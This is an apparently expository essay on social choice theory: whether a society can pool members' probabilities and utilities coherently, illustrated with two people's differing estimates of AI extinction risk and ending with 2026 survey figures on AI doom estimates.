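Subtracting 49 times the first equation from the second leaves −140*b*(*p* − 0.20) = 0, so either Ben has no weight or society's estimate is 20%. By the same steps, either Ada has no weight or society's estimate is 1%.

With equal weights, the failure is visible in the numbers. To keep outcomes apart from states, call the two AI outcomes flourishing and extinction.

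| | In the state where AI would end in catastrophe | In the state where AI would turn out well |
|---|---|---|
| Value of flourishing | 0.01 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 = 0.61 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.80 × 3 = 3.39 |
| Disvalue of extinction | 0.01 × 49 + 0.20 × 7 = 1.89 | 0.99 × 49 + 0.80 × 7 = 54.11 |
| Ratio of disvalue to value | 3.1 | 16.0 |

A single social probability would multiply both entries in a column by the same number, so the ratio would have to be the same in both columns. The ratios differ because Ben's probability for the catastrophe state is twenty times Ada's, so his milder view of extinction dominates there. In the other state their probabilities are close, so Ada's much larger loss counts nearly in full.

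A society with these values would behave oddly. Suppose a die has a 10% chance of bringing extinction and otherwise brings flourishing. Ada values a roll at −4 and Ben at +2, so their society refuses it. But it would welcome a promise to roll the die if AI would have ended in catastrophe, since 0.01 × (−4) + 0.20 × 2 = +0.36. Their society's view of the die therefore depends on whether AI would have ended in catastrophe, even though the die has nothing to do with AI and neither Ada's nor Ben's view of it changes.

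The contradiction arises only if Ada and Ben disagree about both probabilities and utilities. If they had the same doom estimate, the ratio would be 14 in both columns, and society could combine their utilities as Harsanyi proposed. If they had the same utilities, society could use a weighted arithmetic average of their probabilities (linear pooling). Mongin and Pivato (2018) derive both results as special cases of the sum that fails to factor. In the three-outcome AI gamble, two people have equivalent utilities exactly when they have the same acceptance threshold. So the contradiction arises for any two people who differ in both doom estimate and threshold, even if they rank the outcomes alike.

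### How different people have to be

For larger groups, the proof assumes affine independence, which means that no person's utility function equals a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Mongin shows that this is equivalent to the more intuitive condition that, for each person, there are two prospects with known odds such that the person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent between them. Ada and Ben meet this condition because they have different thresholds. At a known extinction risk of 30%, Ben is indifferent between the gamble and life without AI, but Ada is not. At 2%, Ada is indifferent but Ben is not.

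With three people and only three outcomes, affine independence is impossible. Suppose Ada and Ben are joined by Ivy, who has Ada's values but puts catastrophe at 39%. With equal weights, the social value of flourishing is 1 in the catastrophe state and 4 in the other, while the disvalue of extinction is 21 and 84, which is 21 times as large in both states. Their society can therefore follow the weighted sum and honour every unanimous preference while holding a single doom estimate of 20%, with a gain of 5 from flourishing and a loss of 105 from extinction. This works because Ada and Ivy together count like one person with Ada's values and a 20% estimate, the same as Ben's.

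More generally, in this small model the sum factors exactly when doom estimates and acceptance thresholds have zero covariance across the population, with each person counted in proportion to their weight times their stake. A large society could meet that condition by luck or by choosing the weights to fit. Mongin notes similar exceptions in his own setting, and he concedes elsewhere that the independence conditions become harder to interpret with more than two people.

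The exceptions disappear once the list of outcomes includes private matters. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* gives the example of the colour of a person's own shirts. Nearly everyone cares about something that nobody else cares about, which is enough to make their utilities affinely independent. The bicycles made Ada's and Ben's utilities affinely independent in the same way.

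### Acts nobody could carry out

The table of ratios relies on some acts that no AI policy offers. The figure of 54.11 required society to evaluate extinction in the state where AI would turn out well, and 0.61 required it to evaluate flourishing in the state where AI would end in catastrophe. But Savage's theory needs a large supply of acts to derive probabilities from preferences, and Mongin and Pivato confirm that the impossibility theorem needs a rich supply too.

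The contradiction disappears if society ranks only building, not building, and gambles at known odds between life without AI, flourishing and extinction. With equal weights, society's gain is 4 and its stake is 60, and it has to value building at +1.50, the sum of what Ada and Ben each expect. Its doom estimate *p* therefore has to satisfy 4 − 60*p* = 1.50, which gives 4.2%. This is the average of Ada's 1% and Ben's 20%, weighted by their stakes of 50 and 10.

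A society that faces one large decision is better off than the theorems suggest, because it can honour everyone's agreement on that decision and still have one probability and one utility function. But the probability is strange because it depends on people's stakes as well as their beliefs. If Ben came to dread extinction as much as Ada does, his stake would rise, and society's estimated probability of catastrophe would rise with it, even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

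The contradiction also returns when society faces a second decision that depends on the same fact. Suppose it must decide whether to fund medical research that doesn't use AI and will pay off only if AI is too dangerous to build. If Ada and Ben have equal amounts at stake in that research, honouring their agreements about it requires the plain average, 10.5%. Society would then need a doom estimate of 4.2% for the AI decision and 10.5% for the research decision. Both decisions are realistic, so removing the impossible acts weakens the theorem a good deal for a single yes-or-no choice, but much less for a government that has to make many choices under the same uncertainty.

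### Lower standards of coherence

Expected utility is a demanding standard, and the usual way to relax it is to drop Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that when two acts have the same outcome in some states, only the other states should matter for ranking them. According to Mongin and Pivato, the impossibility survives this change as long as society respects statewise dominance, meaning that it prefers one act to another if the first has a better outcome in every state.

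Ada and Ben can break even this modest rule. Compare two plans, each of which uses a lottery with known odds:

| | If AI would have ended in catastrophe | If AI would have turned out well |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 65% flourishing, 5% extinction, otherwise life without AI | Life without AI |
| Plan Y | Life without AI | 15% flourishing, 1% extinction, otherwise life without AI |

Ada expects −0.02 from X and −0.34 from Y, while Ben expects 0.32 from X and 0.30 from Y, so both prefer X. But when their utilities are added together, Y is better in both states. In the catastrophe state, X is worth −0.20 and Y is worth 0. In the other state, X is worth 0 and Y is worth +0.04. So no social estimate of the probability of catastrophe could justify choosing X.

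*Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) gives a less artificial case than these plans or the acts in the proof, and in it following the unanimous preference seems better. A father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever does better in the next school test. Each child cares only about their own years at university and thinks they have a one-in-three chance of winning. Each therefore prefers the certain three years to an expected 2.7 from the contest. Their beliefs conflict, since one of them will win and their chances must add up to one, and the contest always produces eight years in total instead of six. Yet few people would blame the father for listening to his children. Part of the equal plan's appeal is surely its fairness, which a plain sum of utilities ignores.

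Another way to lower the standard is to let people and society be unsure of their own probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* extends the impossibility to people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each probability has an allowance, which is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. A person considers one act at least as good as another only if, at every probability, the first act's expected utility plus the allowance is at least the second's expected utility. Such people may be unable to rank some pairs of acts, and their preferences may be intransitive.

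If society honours unanimity and people's utilities are independent, then any probability that society finds most plausible must also be among the most plausible for everyone who has positive weight. Suppose Ada finds 1% most plausible, Ben finds 20% most plausible, and each regards the other's figure as quite possible. Society must still ignore one of them, even if their figures are as close as 1% and 1.1%.

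The theorem allows for people who have no single favourite probability. If Ada finds everything from 0.5% to 5% equally plausible, and Ben everything from 3% to 30%, society can give weight to both by using only the range from 3% to 5%. Danan and colleagues had earlier established the corresponding result for people who treat each probability as either fully plausible or ruled out. This matters for AI because many people would hesitate to name an exact probability of doom. But published estimates vary so widely that people at opposite extremes are unlikely to share any probability that both find most plausible.

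### Giving up unanimity or giving up coherence

Society can avoid this conflict by honouring fewer unanimous preferences, or by no longer requiring one probability and one utility function. If its utilities could depend on the state, for example, it could have both 3.1 and 16.0 in the table of ratios, but its preferences would then no longer determine its probabilities. Other rules do not use a single social belief.

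Mongin prefers to weaken unanimity, though he calls this preference highly qualified. One reason is that the social observer is a person, such as an insurer who consults a panel of experts, and should meet the same standards of rationality as the experts. Another is that people may be sovereign over their own values but not over facts, and a doom estimate is a judgement of fact that evidence can support or undermine. The ex ante principle gives such judgements the same protection as values. If everyone prefers flourishing to extinction and everyone puts the risk from AI below 10%, society must put it below 10% too, whatever evidence each person has.

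Mongin points out that facts and values are harder to separate than this argument requires. People think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what they believe about its effects. Similarly, someone's utility for "life with advanced AI" will depend partly on guesses about jobs, medicine and politics. A principle meant to protect only values will therefore also protect some factual beliefs. Mongin concludes that the case for respecting unanimity about outcomes alone is shaky, but stronger than the case for respecting unanimity about uncertain acts.

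In the best-known proposal of this kind, Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto principle only for acts whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. Ceron and Vergopoulos object that such restrictions settle every conflict in favour of statewise dominance, which is paternalistic when people are choosing for themselves. They instead weaken both the Pareto principle and statewise dominance, so that society must prefer an act only when both everyone prefers it and it has the better outcome in every state. If society also meets some standard technical conditions, its evaluation of an act must be a weighted average of the expected utility based on its own probability and utility, and a weighted mean of the expected utilities based on each member's own probability and utility.

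The weight on the members' own expectations, *γ*, measures how far society defers to them. In the paper's examples, a society with any *γ* between 3/4 and 20/21 forbids the duel but lets the children have their equal shares. For Ada and Ben, if society's own doom estimate is 10.5%, the value of building on the members' expectations and its value on society's own are in the proportion +1.50 to −2.30, so society builds only if *γ* is above about 61%. The theorem gives no guidance on choosing *γ*, but it shows that a society with any value strictly between 0 and 1 will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference and sometimes violate statewise dominance, unless its members broadly agree on the probabilities.

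Weakening unanimity also means that the observer needs more information. An insurer who honours every unanimous preference needs to know only how the experts rank the policies, but Mongin explains that one who combines the experts' probabilities separately from their utilities must find out what both are.

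## Combining probabilities and values separately: the theorem of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler

Unanimity is most convincing when everyone agrees on the odds. If Ada and Ben both preferred one bet on a fair die to another, their agreement could not depend on conflicting beliefs. In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues proposed that society should be required to follow a unanimous preference only in such cases. They proved that even this modest requirement determines the form of society's probabilities as well as its utilities.

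### The restricted Pareto condition

Gilboa and colleagues call an act a *lottery* if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its possible outcomes. Not building AI is a lottery, because everyone is certain of the result. Rolling a fair die that brings extinction on a 1 and flourishing otherwise is also a lottery. Building AI is not, because Ada puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Ben puts it at 20%.

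The *restricted Pareto condition* requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Suppose that every member of society, and society itself, ranks acts by expected utility, and that events can be divided as finely as one likes. Then the condition holds if and only if both of these are true:

- Society's probability for every event is a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, *P*₀(*E*) = Σ*w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*E*), with weights that add up to one.
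- Society's utility for every outcome is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, *u*₀(*c*) = Σ*a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*c*).

The first formula is linear pooling. Each *w*ᵢ is a person's *belief weight* and each *a*ᵢ their *value weight*.

A society that follows the formulas can give weight to everyone and still have one set of beliefs and values, which the ex ante Pareto principle made impossible. Gilboa and colleagues also welcomed the result because, if nobody could combine everyone's preferences, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent the people who voted against it.

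### The proof

Suppose everyone gives an event *E* a probability of one half. Take two outcomes, *x* and *y*, where society prefers *x*. One act leads to *x* if *E* happens and to *y* otherwise, and another act does the reverse. Everyone thinks each act gives an even chance of *x* or *y*, so everyone is indifferent between the acts, whatever they think of *x* and *y*. Both acts are lotteries, so society must be indifferent too. Since society prefers *x* to *y*, it can be indifferent between the acts only if it also gives *E* a probability of one half.

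Suppose each person considers two events, *A* and *B*, equally likely. Ada might give each a probability of 1%, and Ben might give each 20%. Let *F* be the event that a fair coin lands heads and *A* happens, or lands tails and *B* doesn't happen. Ada's probability for *F* is half of 1% plus half of 99%, and Ben's is half of 20% plus half of 80%. Both come to one half, so society must give *F* one half as well. Society's probability for *F* would be below one half if it thought *B* more likely than *A*, and above one half if it thought *A* more likely, so it must give *A* and *B* the same probability. Its probability for an event therefore depends only on the probabilities its members give that event.

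The coin is a shortcut, because it assumes that society also regards the coin as fair and independent of *A* and *B*. The real proof uses Lyapunov's theorem. Each event has a list of the probabilities that society and each of its members give to it. If events can be divided as finely as one likes, the theorem guarantees that any weighted average of two events' lists is also the list of some event. Some event therefore has a probability, for society and every member, exactly halfway between those of "*A* happens" and "*B* doesn't happen", and it can replace *F*.

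The same theorem shows that if every member puts the probability of one event a third of the way between the probabilities of two others, society does too. A function of the members' probabilities that preserves all such proportions and gives an impossible event zero must be a weighted sum of those probabilities. The weights add up to one because every member, and society, gives probability one to an event that is sure to happen.

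The result for utilities is easier to prove. Lyapunov's theorem also guarantees agreed events of every probability, so every gamble at known odds has a matching lottery. Everyone assigns the same probabilities to a lottery's outcomes, so Harsanyi's theorem applies and social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Conversely, a society that follows both formulas gives every agreed event its agreed probability, because the weights add up to one. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the weighted sum of their utilities is the same for both, so society is indifferent too.

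### One set of belief weights for every subject

The restricted Pareto condition applies only to acts whose odds nobody disputes, but it still constrains society's probability of AI catastrophe, which Ada and Ben dispute. With two people, society's probability for one disputed event determines their belief weights, and therefore its probability for every other event. Suppose Ada puts the chance of a recession next year at 10% and Ben puts it at 30%. If society settles on 15%, Ada's belief weight must be 75% and Ben's 25%. Society's probability of AI catastrophe is then 75% of Ada's 1% plus 25% of Ben's 20%, or 5.75%.

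This is hard to accept if Ada knows a great deal about AI and Ben knows a great deal about the economy. A sensible society would rely mostly on her judgment about AI and mostly on his about the economy, but linear pooling with fixed weights doesn't allow this.

*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) gives a reason to resist the whole step from values to beliefs. Finding the right probability is an epistemic problem and combining people's interests is an ethical one, so there is no reason to expect one theorem, or even the same data, to solve both. The paper points to weaker Pareto conditions, due to Mongin and Pivato, that require a weighted sum of utilities but don't constrain society's beliefs. An older school that Mongin describes also applies unanimity only to outcomes, and leaves society to form its probabilities from all the relevant information. Mongin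 finds this approach rather uninformative, but it would suit a government with its own evidence about AI, which might reasonably arrive at an estimate above 20% or below 1%. No ordinary average of Ada's and Ben's views could produce such an estimate.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, or even require them to be positive. Belief weights of −1 for Ada and 2 for Ben add up to one and give a doom estimate of 39%, almost twice the higher of their two estimates. For two people who disagree, suitable weights can produce any doom estimate from 0% to 100%.

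Society's utilities can be just as unconstrained. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, points out that when there are at least as many people as outcomes, their utilities can usually be combined to give any utility function. If life without advanced AI is given a utility of zero, Ada and Ben are enough to make this possible for the three-outcome gamble. The theorem alone would even let their society prefer extinction to flourishing.

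Further conditions rule this out. If society must also weakly prefer one lottery to another whenever everyone does, it can use value weights that are all zero or positive. A similar condition for beliefs requires society to consider one event at least as likely as another whenever everyone does, though Mongin's urn example counts against this condition as a general rule. Under both conditions, Ada and Ben's society has a doom estimate between 1% and 20% and an acceptance threshold between 2% and 30%, so it could still accept or refuse.

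Gilboa and colleagues note that their theorem also allows dictatorship, since one person can have all the weight. It even allows a society to take its beliefs from one person and its values from another. With Ada's beliefs and Ben's values, the society would estimate the risk at 1% and accept up to 30%. With Ben's beliefs and Ada's values, it would estimate the risk at 20% and accept only up to 2%.

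### Counting interests equally and beliefs unequally

A less extreme use of separate weights is to count everyone's interests equally while giving better-informed people more say about probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues suggest in a 2001 draft that equal weights might be especially suitable for beliefs, because probabilities are naturally comparable between people. But being comparable doesn't make everyone's estimates equally good.

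As before, with equal value weights, Ada and Ben's society accepts the gamble only if its doom estimate is below 6.7%. If Ada's belief weight is *w*, the estimate in percent is *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 20 = 20 − 19*w*. This is below 6.7 only if *w* is above about 0.7.

| Ada's belief weight | Society's doom estimate | Expected gain from building |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −8.00 |
| 50% | 10.5% | −2.30 |
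| 70.2% | 6.7% | 0 |
| 80% | 4.8% | +1.12 |
| 100% | 1% | +3.40 |

The 70% figure depends on the value weights. If Ada had three-quarters of the value weight, society would be more cautious and would accept only if her belief weight exceeded 86%. If she had a quarter of the value weight, a belief weight of 39% would be enough.

Suppose instead that society gave each person's beliefs the same weight as that person's values. It would then refuse the gamble, though both people want it, unless Ada's share of the weight was below about 14% or above about 92%.

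Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, observes that the earlier frameworks let a social planner choose any weights. To introduce the problem, he uses the example of experts who disagree about whether AI will bring medical advances or human extinction, though his worked applications concern other subjects. In his own framework, the planner gives more weight to people who are surer of their beliefs, which would help only if confident people were also more accurate.

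### The case for overruling Ada and Ben

If belief weights and value weights are both equal, society refuses a gamble that Ada and Ben each want to take. The main argument for refusing is that Ada and Ben disagree about a fact. In the 2001 draft, Gilboa and colleagues argue that in questions of social welfare, only probabilities can be correct or incorrect. In their example, Mary prefers the first of two cups because she thinks it holds coffee and the other holds tea. Everyone else is convinced that it's the other way round, but doesn't mind which cup she drinks. The stronger version of the ex ante Pareto principle then requires society to prefer the first cup. Gilboa and colleagues think that any preference society has shouldn't rest on this formal application of the principle.

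Ada is in a similar position. If the risk is really 10.5%, building AI has an expected loss of 4.25 by her own values. A society that refuses to build it on her behalf still uses her values and replaces only her probability.

Ben, by contrast, would still expect to gain at society's estimate. Society denies him the gamble because Ada has a large expected loss at that estimate, though she doesn't believe she does. He could fairly complain that he is giving up something he wants in order to protect someone who also wants it.

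The case against the duel was also stronger in one respect, because an outsider can reject the duellists' agreement without knowing who is the better shot. To overrule Ada and Ben, however, society has to trust its pooled figure, which neither of them believes, more than Ada's.

### Paternalism

The charge of paternalism applies here. Gilboa and colleagues anticipate it in the draft, conceding that a liberal society might have no preferences about matters like the duel. Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, defends "benevolent paternalism" towards trades that people make only because their beliefs conflict. He adds that the usual reason for intervening disappears when people agree on a probability, even if nobody can show that the probability is right, and he warns that intervening too often could harm the economy.

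Having no preference about Mary's cups is reasonable, because she can drink what she likes. It is less useful for AI, since building it and not building it both affect everyone.

Mori (2026) makes this distinction precise in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*. He calls society paternalistic if it ranks options differently from the only person they affect. His example is a law that makes car passengers wear seat belts. Both society and the passenger want to avoid injury, but society is more cautious about the risk.

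If we extend this definition to people's own probabilities, overruling Ada and Ben about AI is not paternalistic, because the decision affects them both, but overruling Ada about her bicycle is paternalistic. She would rather bet on the ten-sided die, but society prefers to give her the bet on catastrophe, which it considers 10.5% likely. A society can avoid this paternalism by letting people choose their own bets, even if it uses pooled probabilities for shared decisions.

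It might seem better to require society to defer to each person's beliefs whenever that person thinks only their own prospects are at stake. Mori shows that this rule can contradict itself. In his example, two people each want a prize, and there are two plans for awarding the prizes:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's probability | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Second person's probability | 25% | 25% | 50% |
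| Winners under plan *f* | Both | First person | Neither |
| Winners under plan *g* | Neither | Second person | Both |

The first person thinks the second has a 50% chance under either plan, so he believes the choice concerns only himself. He prefers *f*, which he thinks gives him a 75% chance instead of 25%. The second person likewise believes the first has a 50% chance either way, and prefers *g* for the same reason, so society cannot defer to both.

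Mori therefore requires deference only when everyone agrees on the odds, as Gilboa and colleagues do. Suppose people's concern for themselves is separable from their concern for others, and at least one person cares about their own outcome. Then society's utility must be a positively weighted sum of the utilities people assign to their own outcomes, and its probabilities must again be a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to one. So a principle meant to prevent paternalism about people's own lives also leads to pooled beliefs. It also has a large effect on values, since if much of Ada's dread of extinction is concern for other people, that part would no longer count in the sum, although it could still influence the weights.

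Cleo and Dev, who both refuse the gamble, are a harder case for anyone who favours overruling a unanimous preference. With equal weights, their society would build AI although both oppose it. Many people who were comfortable with refusing a gamble on Ada's behalf will object to imposing one on Cleo and Dev, even though separate aggregation treats the two cases alike. They may believe that nobody should be exposed to a deadly risk without consent. That view is reasonable, but it concerns rights and does not follow from the theorem.

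Another response is to let people talk before society overrules them. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, model a discussion in which each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's. Suppose Ada gives equal weight to her own view and Ben's, while Ben gives three-quarters of the weight to his own. After one round she is at 10.5% and he is at 15.25%, and further rounds bring them both to about 13.7%. Ada then opposes building, so there is no longer a unanimous preference to overrule. The model assumes that people keep moving towards each other, which may not happen in real disagreements about AI.

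### Stronger conditions and fixed weights

In a 2021 paper that Mudekereza summarises, Billot and Qu propose a "belief-proof" Pareto condition. It applies when every person would prefer the act under every member's probabilities (that is, when everyone's preference is robust in Levi's sense), even if they disagree on the odds. Ada's preference isn't robust, so the condition doesn't apply to her agreement with Ben. If Ben's estimate were 1.5%, it would apply, and society would have to build too. The restricted Pareto condition still wouldn't apply, because their estimates would differ.

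When society ranks acts by expected utility, the belief-proof condition holds if and only if society's probabilities and utilities are weighted averages of individuals' probabilities and utilities, with no negative weights. Whichever of their estimates they used, Ada and Ben would both rather have a prize depend on a one-in-four chance than on AI catastrophe. Society must therefore put the probability of catastrophe at no more than 25%, which rules out the doom estimate of 39%. The condition doesn't determine the weights, and one person can still have all the weight.

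Brandl goes further and determines the weights. The 2004 theorem takes one set of individual preferences as given, so it would let society choose new weights whenever someone changed their mind. Brandl instead looks for a rule that covers every possible set of preferences and treats them consistently. Two of his axioms do most of the work:

- *Restricted monotonicity.* Suppose society is indifferent between two acts, and one member has no preferences about anything. That member then comes to prefer the first act, while agreeing with society's existing beliefs about the odds of both. Society should now prefer the first act too.
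- *Independence of redundant acts.* An act is redundant if the remaining acts include one that everyone likes exactly as much. Society's ranking of the remaining acts should not change when people's preferences about redundant acts do.

The first axiom, together with some standard conditions, makes each person's weights depend only on that person's own preferences. The second axiom makes the weights constant, so a person's belief weight can't rise because they come to dread extinction more. Each person then has two fixed positive weights, one for beliefs and one for values. If the rule must also treat everyone symmetrically, only one rule is left. It averages everyone's probabilities, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and adds up the rescaled utilities. It leaves out people who are indifferent about everything. Brandl calls this rule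 belief-averaging and relative utilitarianism.

His proof needs at least three people and four outcomes, but the rule can be applied to Ada and Ben. If flourishing is the best outcome for both and extinction the worst, rescaling gives each a stake of 1. Ada's gain becomes 0.02 and Ben's 0.30. Society's threshold is the average of theirs, 16%, and its doom estimate is 10.5%, so it builds. With equal stakes, society compares the average threshold with the average doom estimate, so it cannot overrule people who all accept or all refuse the AI gamble. It will still overrule some other unanimous preferences, such as the one about Ada's bicycle.

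Rescaling achieves this by assuming that the difference between flourishing and extinction matters equally to Ada and Ben, which contradicts their original utilities. Brandl thinks that rescaling makes sense only if the list of outcomes includes the best and worst that could happen to each person. The choice of list can then determine society's decision. Suppose we add an outcome so bad for Ben that his utilities span 30 units instead of 10, while Ada's range stays the same. Ben's rescaled stake in AI falls to a third, society's threshold drops to 9%, and society refuses to build, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

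## Telling doom estimates apart from values

A society that combines probabilities and values separately needs to know both for each of its members. Ada's and Ben's numbers are invented, but a real government would have to measure real ones. People's choices alone cannot fully separate their probabilities from their values, although observing choices is the obvious way to measure both.

### What choices reveal

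Ada's acceptance of the AI gamble shows only that her doom estimate is below her threshold, but offering her more choices seems to reveal both numbers. The government could first offer her a die roll that brings extinction at known odds and flourishing otherwise. She would refuse whenever the risk of extinction was above 2%, which gives her threshold. The government could then let her choose between a bicycle she gets if AI would have ended in catastrophe and a known chance of a bicycle. She would switch from one to the other when the known chance was 1%, which gives her doom estimate.

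The bicycle method assumes that a bicycle is worth the same to Ada in both states. If somebody builds AI, that assumption fails, because Ada can't use a bicycle if she is dead. She would give up nothing for a prize that arrives only after extinction, whether she thought extinction was 1% or 90% likely. Anyone who inferred her probabilities from her bets would conclude that she thought extinction was impossible. If nobody builds AI, the bicycle keeps its value, but nobody can find out whether she has won it.

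Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, but a loan avoids this problem by paying them up front. Suppose Ada and Ben both expect somebody to build AI. A lender gives Ben $100 today, and he promises to repay a larger sum in 30 years if humanity is still around. Ignoring interest, Ben breaks even at $125, because he thinks there is an 80% chance that he will have to pay. Ada would break even at about $101, because she puts that chance at about 99%.

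But how much a borrower will promise to repay also depends on how rich he expects to be if he survives. If Ben expects successful AI to make him so rich that a dollar is worth half as much to him as it is now, he will promise up to $250. Someone who puts the risk at 60% and expects a dollar to keep its value will promise the same amount, so the lender cannot tell from the amount whether a borrower expects doom or wealth.

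### Two descriptions of the same person

Utility is *state-dependent* when the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs. Mongin gives the standard example, in which the two states are a person living and that person dying.

When a person's utilities depend on the state, we can't recover their probabilities from their choices. A person values an act by multiplying the probability *p*(*s*) of each state *s* by the utility of the act's outcome in that state, then adding the products. If we replace *p*(*s*) with another probability *q*(*s*) and multiply every utility in that state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), each product stays the same, so the person's ranking of acts does too. This works for any *q* that assigns zero probability to the same states as *p*.

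Ada could therefore have a double who shares Ben's doom estimate:

| | Ada | Ada's double |
|---|---|---|
| Doom estimate | 1% | 20% |
| Utility of flourishing, if AI would turn out well | 1 | 1.24 |
| Utility of extinction, if AI would end in catastrophe | −49 | −2.45 |
| Expected gain from building | +0.50 | +0.50 |

Ada and her double would make the same choice between any two acts, including every gamble with dice or bicycles, so no choice could reveal the difference between them. But under separate aggregation, the social decision can depend on that difference. With equal weights, a society of Ada and Ben has a doom estimate of 10.5% and expects −2.30 from building, so it refuses. Ben and the double both estimate doom at 20%, and a society of those two expects +1.50 from building, so it builds.

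Savage's theory selects Ada's description by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. He needs this assumption to show that a person's preferences determine their probabilities exactly. Mongin notes that the assumption partly begs the question, since even preferences that fit it perfectly also fit infinitely many descriptions in which utility depends on the state.

The assumption is at least reasonable for extinction. Ada's double would have to think extinction about 25 times worse in the state where AI would turn out well than in the one where it would end in catastrophe, and it is hard to see why anyone would think that. The assumption is less safe for money, or for life without advanced AI, which someone might enjoy more if they knew that going without AI had spared them a catastrophe. The same difficulty arises in finance, where the economist Darrell Duffie has used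 it to argue against regulating bets.

### Asking people instead

In 1983, the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people what they would prefer *if* they held a given probability, a remedy Mongin adopts for his own analysis. The answers reveal people's utilities in each state, and comparing those utilities with their actual preferences reveals their actual probabilities.

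Asking Ada and her double to imagine the same risk would distinguish them. If both imagined a 10% risk, Ada would expect −4 from building and refuse. Her double would expect about +0.87 and accept, since the double's threshold is about 34%.

Mongin reports that the economist Jacques Drèze rejected this method because it depends on what people say, which Drèze thought unreliable in principle. Mongin himself worries that a preference based on a probability people don't hold may make no sense to them. But some people clearly can separate their values from their probabilities, as Aaronson did with his Faust parameter and his doom estimate.

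State-dependent utility also avoids the impossibility theorems only in part. Without restrictions, it leaves probabilities undetermined. Mongin shows that once hypothetical preferences determine them, versions of the contradiction return, although these need stronger technical assumptions and apply only to some states.

For AI risk, then, a government would have to rely on what people say. Statements are weaker evidence than choices, but choices about extinction would not provide much evidence anyway.

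### Describing outcomes more finely

The philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse raised a different objection to separate aggregation. Describing the outcomes in more detail can reverse its result even if nobody's preferences change.

"Life after AI" is open to this objection, because its value to a person depends partly on which future they expect. Suppose that Ada's gain of 1 and Ben's gain of 3 are averages over two futures, with these probabilities if AI turns out well:

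| | Ada's probability | Ada's utility | Ben's probability | Ben's utility | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the work | 10% | 10 | 90% | 2 | 12 |
| People keep working, with AI's help | 90% | 0 | 10% | 12 | 12 |
| Life after AI, undivided | | 1 | | 3 | 4 |

Ada and Ben would each get the most utility from the future they consider least likely. Whichever future arrives, their utilities add up to 12, although the undivided outcome seemed to be worth only 4. At a doom estimate of 10.5%, society's expected utility from building is now 0.895 × 12 − 0.105 × 56 = +4.86, instead of −2.30. Society therefore builds, even though Ada's and Ben's own expected utilities have not changed from +0.50 and +1.00.

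A further detail can reverse the verdict again. Suppose Ada and Ben favour different arrangements for controlling AI. In either future, each is 90% sure that their own favourite will prevail, and would gain 1 if it did and lose 9 if it didn't. This adds nothing to either person's expected utility, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. But whichever arrangement prevails, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 9, so their combined utility falls by 8. The sum drops from 12 to 4, and society is back at −2.30. Adding up what each person expects for themselves still gives +1.50 under all three descriptions.

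A defender of separate aggregation can reply that these reversals are improvements, because each one reveals a factual disagreement that the coarser description had hidden. The right description would include everything anyone cares about, so no further detail could reverse the verdict. This seems correct in principle, but nobody can describe life after AI that fully, so society could never be sure that the next detail would not change its decision. Survey designers can reduce the problem by asking about specific futures rather than about "AI going well".

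### Doom estimates in 2026

The word "catastrophe" also covers several outcomes, and published doom estimates depend heavily on which one the question describes and on who answers it. A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University answering an adapted version of that question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives expert forecasts of AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Growiec and Prettner report figures from the forecasting website Metaculus for extinction or near-extinction.

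| Group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Mean 50.5% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress to 2030 is slow | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress to 2030 is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 10% |
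| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI, by 2100 | About 3% |

The Harvard figure is probably high mainly because people who attend such an event are already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also mentions differences in wording and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

In the expert panel, "slow" progress means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The two medians differ fivefold, so a single doom estimate can leave out a lot. Someone might say 5% because they think rapid progress is unlikely, or because they think it would be fairly safe.

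*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* notes that domain experts and superforecasters still differ about tenfold in their estimates of existential risk. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The two groups agree much more closely about smaller disasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

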